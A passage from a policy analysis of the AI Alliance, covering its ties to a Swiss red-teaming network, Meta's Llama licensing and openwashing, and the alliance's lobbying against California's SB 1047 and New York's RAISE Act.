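The other project is a red-teaming network. The ETH AI Center and the Swiss foreign ministry launched it as a pilot in Davos in January 2024, about six weeks after the alliance began. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Carmela Troncoso of EPFL shared the academic lead.

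Microsoft (2024) described how the network would operate. Companies would tell the researchers which kinds of attack worried them, and the researchers would try these out. The members would see the results first, so that they could fix the problems before the public learned of them. All findings would then go into a database of attacks and defences.

Twelve organisations had signed up to the network by its launch. They included IBM and Hugging Face, which also belonged to the alliance, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, whose companies had stayed out of it. Meta was not among the twelve. The only documented connection between the network and the alliance is a remark by IBM's Alessandro Curioni, who called the network "a great complement" to initiatives such as the alliance, which suggests that even IBM saw the two as separate.

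### How ETH Zurich's president described the alliance

In *Scaling trustworthy AI*, an article the World Economic Forum published around its annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, ETH Zurich's president presented the alliance as an example of the global collaboration that trustworthy AI requires. The president noted that the alliance had grown to more than 140 members in 23 countries in its first year.

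The article gives one example of joint work, a "roadmap" for open-source AI in Europe that the alliance developed with ETH Zurich's AI Ethics and Policy Network. This roadmap is the roundtable report. The president did not mention the board seat, which was still vacant at the time, and credited Apertus to ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre without connecting it to the alliance.

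## Is the alliance a lobby for its founders?

The charge that the AI Alliance lobbies for IBM and Meta combines three claims: the two companies profit from open models, the alliance pushes for regulation that suits them, and universities lend the alliance credibility without controlling what it asks for. Any of these could be true without the others. Even if all three are true, the policies it supports could still be good for the public.

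### How free models make money

Weiss described the launch as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Giving away an expensive product makes sense as a challenge only if the company earns its money elsewhere. OpenAI sells access to its models, so once customers can download a similar model for free, it has to lower its prices or offer something better. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving away Llama, and it benefits when outsiders improve the software its engineers use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not the company's business model.

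IBM gains in a different way. Suppose a bank has $1 million for an AI system, and a closed model would cost $400,000. If the bank downloads a free model, it has $400,000 more to spend on the computers, management software and consultants it still needs to run the model and connect it to the bank's records. IBM sells all three. Economists call such products complements. When one gets cheaper, demand for the others tends to rise. AMD, Intel and Dell, which make chips or servers, have the same interest.

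The alliance has made part of this argument itself. In a March comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote that open models were probably pressing closed developers to lower their prices and "compete against free", and presented this as a benefit to customers. The incentive is therefore real, but the price cuts that hurt the founders' rivals also help the public. It is unclear how much either company has earned this way.

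### Is Llama open source?

In software, "open source" generally means that anyone may use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition and approves licences that meet it. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence did not meet that definition. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. The licence also barred people from using Llama's output to improve other language models. Meta kept the user limit in later versions.

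This is the standard example of openwashing. Meta got the reputation of an open-source developer while keeping Llama from its largest competitors. In Meta's defence, the user limit affects only a few companies, and a definition written for source code fits AI models poorly. The alliance argued similarly in its March 2025 comment, which called a formal definition of open-source AI "premature". But the Open Source Initiative had published one five months earlier, which requires detailed information about the training data. The alliance instead used "open" for models whose weights are public under a permissive licence that allows research and commercial use. This definition requires neither data nor code, so Meta can argue that Llama qualifies.

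The open source label also has legal value. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the Act creates certain exemptions for open source, so a developer may save legal work by qualifying. According to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, the MIT and Apache licences meet the Act's definition but Llama 4's licence does not. This is a lobbyist's interpretation, not a court ruling. IBM releases its Granite models under the Apache licence, so the complaint applies only to Meta.

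Meta has since become less open. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Many companies would withhold the weights of a model they thought they could sell. Llama's openness was a business decision, and Meta could reverse it for the next model whenever the business changed.

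### What the alliance has asked governments for

The alliance has never hidden its policy work. Five of its texts from 2024 and 2025 give a good picture of what it wants:

| Text | Main requests | In whose name |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance comment on draft US guidance about misuse, 2024 | Consider everyone who builds on or uses a model, not mainly its developer; weigh benefits as well as risks | The alliance, with a note that it does not speak for any particular member |
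| AI Alliance statement on California's SB 1047, 2024 | A veto | "Members of the AI Alliance", without names |
| AI Alliance comment on the US AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Prefer open models in government purchasing; no export controls on them; a permanent national computing resource for researchers | The alliance, with the same note about members |
| AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025 | Explain why new AI laws are needed; support open-source development | No signature |
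| AI Alliance (2025) letter on New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 | Do not move the bill forward | The AI Alliance Association |

Neither ETH Zurich nor any other member signed any of these by name. The alliance told federal agencies that it was not speaking for any particular member, but it wrote to California as "members of the AI Alliance", a group that includes ETH Zurich.

The alliance also took part in the main US consultation on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, opened it in February 2024, and NTIA (2024) reported more than 300 comments. The alliance wanted regulators to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what existing technology makes possible. For example, if anyone can find instructions for a crime with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

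Others besides the founders held this position. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises a comment from Stanford and Princeton researchers who also recommended policies based on marginal risk. The non-profit research group EleutherAI warned that restrictions would be costly and bring little benefit. The NTIA advised against restricting weights "at this time" and recommended that the government keep watching for specific risks, and the AI Alliance welcomed this advice. Under a marginal-risk approach, however, a series of small steps could add up to a large risk, because each release becomes part of the existing technology against which regulators judge the next one.

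The founders' interests are easier to see in the comment on misuse. Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers to keep the ability to monitor a model's use and withdraw access. Developers of open-weight models cannot follow that advice. The alliance wanted responsibility for each risk to fall to whoever could best reduce it. It argued that a developer cannot know whether a customer will use a model to summarise lunch menus or terrorist threats, so the customer should assess that risk.

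This argument is good for ordinary errors but poor for deliberate misuse, where the person using the model causes the harm. It also puts other members at a disadvantage, because moving responsibility from developers to the companies that build on their models would relieve IBM and Meta as developers and give many smaller companies more to do.

The alliance also promoted its members' products. In its feedback to California, it listed five specialised open models as examples of what open development had achieved. Three came from IBM, including one made jointly with NASA.

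No formal submission by the alliance on the EU's AI Act has been found. The closest thing is the 2025 roundtable with ETH Zurich, which the AI Alliance's *Harnessing open-source AI for Europe’s digital future* links to the Act's development.

### The fights over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The alliance raised concerns in May 2024 and later supported a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

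Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* identifies four significant false or misleading claims that opponents made about the bill, including one about the reach of its "kill switch" requirement. The alliance's veto statement repeats none of them, but it is hard to check because it cites no clause of the bill. Brookings also found real problems with the bill. Under the May version, one company could keep altering another's model without taking over the liability, which gave developers of open models good reason to object.

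The AI Alliance campaigned more loudly against New York's RAISE Act. The version that legislators first passed barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. In a letter of 10 June 2025, the alliance called the obligations "unworkable" and the bill a likely "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It argued that developers could not foresee every misuse, that the reporting rules would create busywork, and that the amount of computation used in training was a bad proxy for risk.

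The last point is fair, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. The claim about a ban is less convincing. The bill prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk, so it would have stopped the release of large open models in general only if most of them carried such a risk, or if developers were too afraid of the uncertainty to release them. The alliance relied on the second possibility but gave no evidence of how likely it was.

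In November the alliance began running advertisements against the bill, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025) wrote in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, that they probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people. The headline could have come from any business lobby, and it doesn't mention openness, which a campaign for open science might be expected to lead with.

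Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text nearly identical to a California law, SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The version she signed in December dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, lowered the fines and gave companies longer to report incidents.

The alliance got much of what it wanted, but it was probably not the main cause. The San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in New York and California, funded by Californian technology interests. Meta can also lobby by itself. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech company. Even the higher estimate for the New York advertisements is less than half a percent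 of that. If the alliance is useful to Meta as a lobby, it is more likely because of its members' names than its money.

### The trade association

The 501(c)(6) association, which the alliance announced ten days after the New York letter, now does this work. The AI Alliance says it will "independently and assertively" advocate for open-source AI, and warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". For 2026 and 2027 it plans a publicity campaign with expert voices and public sign-ons, explanatory publications, and briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies. It also wants to write an AI version of the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the Clinton administration's 1997 policy that let private companies take the lead in developing online trade.

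Members' dues pay for this advocacy, and the association tells members that they cannot deduct the share spent on lobbying from their taxes. Members who pay more have more influence. The top tier has seats on the policy steering committee, the second tier, Gold, can vote for the committee, and the two cheaper tiers have neither right. The membership page lists neither prices nor the tiers IBM and Meta belong to, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the advocacy the founders fund.

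### What universities lend and what they control

Field complained mainly about the universities. The alliance's members include Cornell, New York University and Carnegie Mellon, and it claimed in its letter to represent "academic experts". Field asked nine universities and engineering schools whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern University replied, and it did not comment before publication. Field did not mention ETH Zurich.

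The universities' silence doesn't show that they were unaware, let alone that they disagreed. But their reasons for joining seem to have little to do with state legislation. In the UW–Madison Data Science Institute's *UW–Madison Joins the AI Alliance*, the institute's director, Kyle Cranmer, said the university joined because it believes in openness, trust and scientific rigour. A university can hold these beliefs and still support the RAISE Act.

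The universities have some influence on the alliance's projects, because academic members sit on the committee that oversees them. They have much less influence on policy. The association's published boards have consisted of people from companies, its membership page lists no tier for universities, and joining the lab, which is free, gives them no vote on the policy committee. The alliance had planned a seat for ETH Zurich only on the lab's board. No public record shows that the alliance consulted its academic members before it opposed either bill.

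This is the best-supported part of the charge, but it is a complaint about consent and would apply equally if the alliance were lobbying for excellent laws. The alliance could resolve most of the complaint by naming the members who support each letter.

### The critics and the replies

Direct criticism of the alliance's lobbying is scarce, and Field's article is the main example. Lazzaro's suspicion at the launch was about the meaning of "open", not about legislation. Field's account also needs some care, because it lists President Biden's executive order on AI among the policies the alliance had lobbied against, whereas the alliance quoted that order's principles with approval in its 2024 statement on open weights.

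Most other critics write about corporate open AI in general. In *The Openness Imperative*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Tiwari warns that companies could use openness as a "fake veneer of positivity" while they consolidate their power. Tiwari wants models that call themselves open source to meet the Open Source Initiative's full definition. In OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026), Amanda Brock, who leads that British open-source organisation, sees a risk of a new form of openwashing as part of "policy capture". Neither accuses the alliance, and Brock's report even covers the alliance's reception in Delhi. Their arguments apply to the alliance only as far as its own record supports them.

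The alliance's defenders have three good replies. The alliance declares its advocacy openly, including the tax treatment of its dues. Its members include public bodies and non-profits with no model to sell. And a policy can benefit both its sponsors and the public. For instance, a ban on exporting American open models would hurt both Meta and researchers in Zurich who want to study the models.

Independent groups have made similar requests. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the Open Source Initiative describes seeking changes to the EU's code of practice for AI developers because the first draft would have made compliance impossible for open-source projects. The organisation is very unlikely to be acting for Meta, given their dispute over Llama.

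By 2026 even developers of closed models publicly supported open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It first had 25 signatories, including IBM, Meta and Microsoft. The version that Microsoft (2026) published has more than 250, among them Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but neither the alliance nor ETH Zurich. Evidently a company can now support open weights without opening its best models. Such support therefore looks less like a tactic against closed developers, but signing is also weaker evidence of principle.

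### What would tell the two readings apart

The alliance's letters to governments so far do little to show whether it is devoted to openness or to its founders, because the founders stood to gain from nearly everything in them. The exceptions cost the founders nothing. For example, public computing power for researchers mainly helps universities, and taxpayers pay for it.

Support for a rule that costs the founders money would be much better evidence. The alliance could ask governments to reserve the term "open source" for models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which would exclude Llama. It could ask public agencies to prefer fully open models such as Apertus over open-weight ones. Or it could propose what it considers a workable safety duty for the largest developers, instead of only opposing legislators' proposals.

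Meta's move towards closed models is another test of the alliance's independence. If Meta comes to depend on selling access to its models, free alternatives will hurt it as they now hurt OpenAI. If the alliance still campaigned for free models, it would be working against one of its founders, although IBM would still benefit. The alliance has already shown some signs of independence by conceding that open weights leave the important decisions with the original developer. It has not yet demanded that governments address this, and its planned policy framework would be the obvious place to do so.
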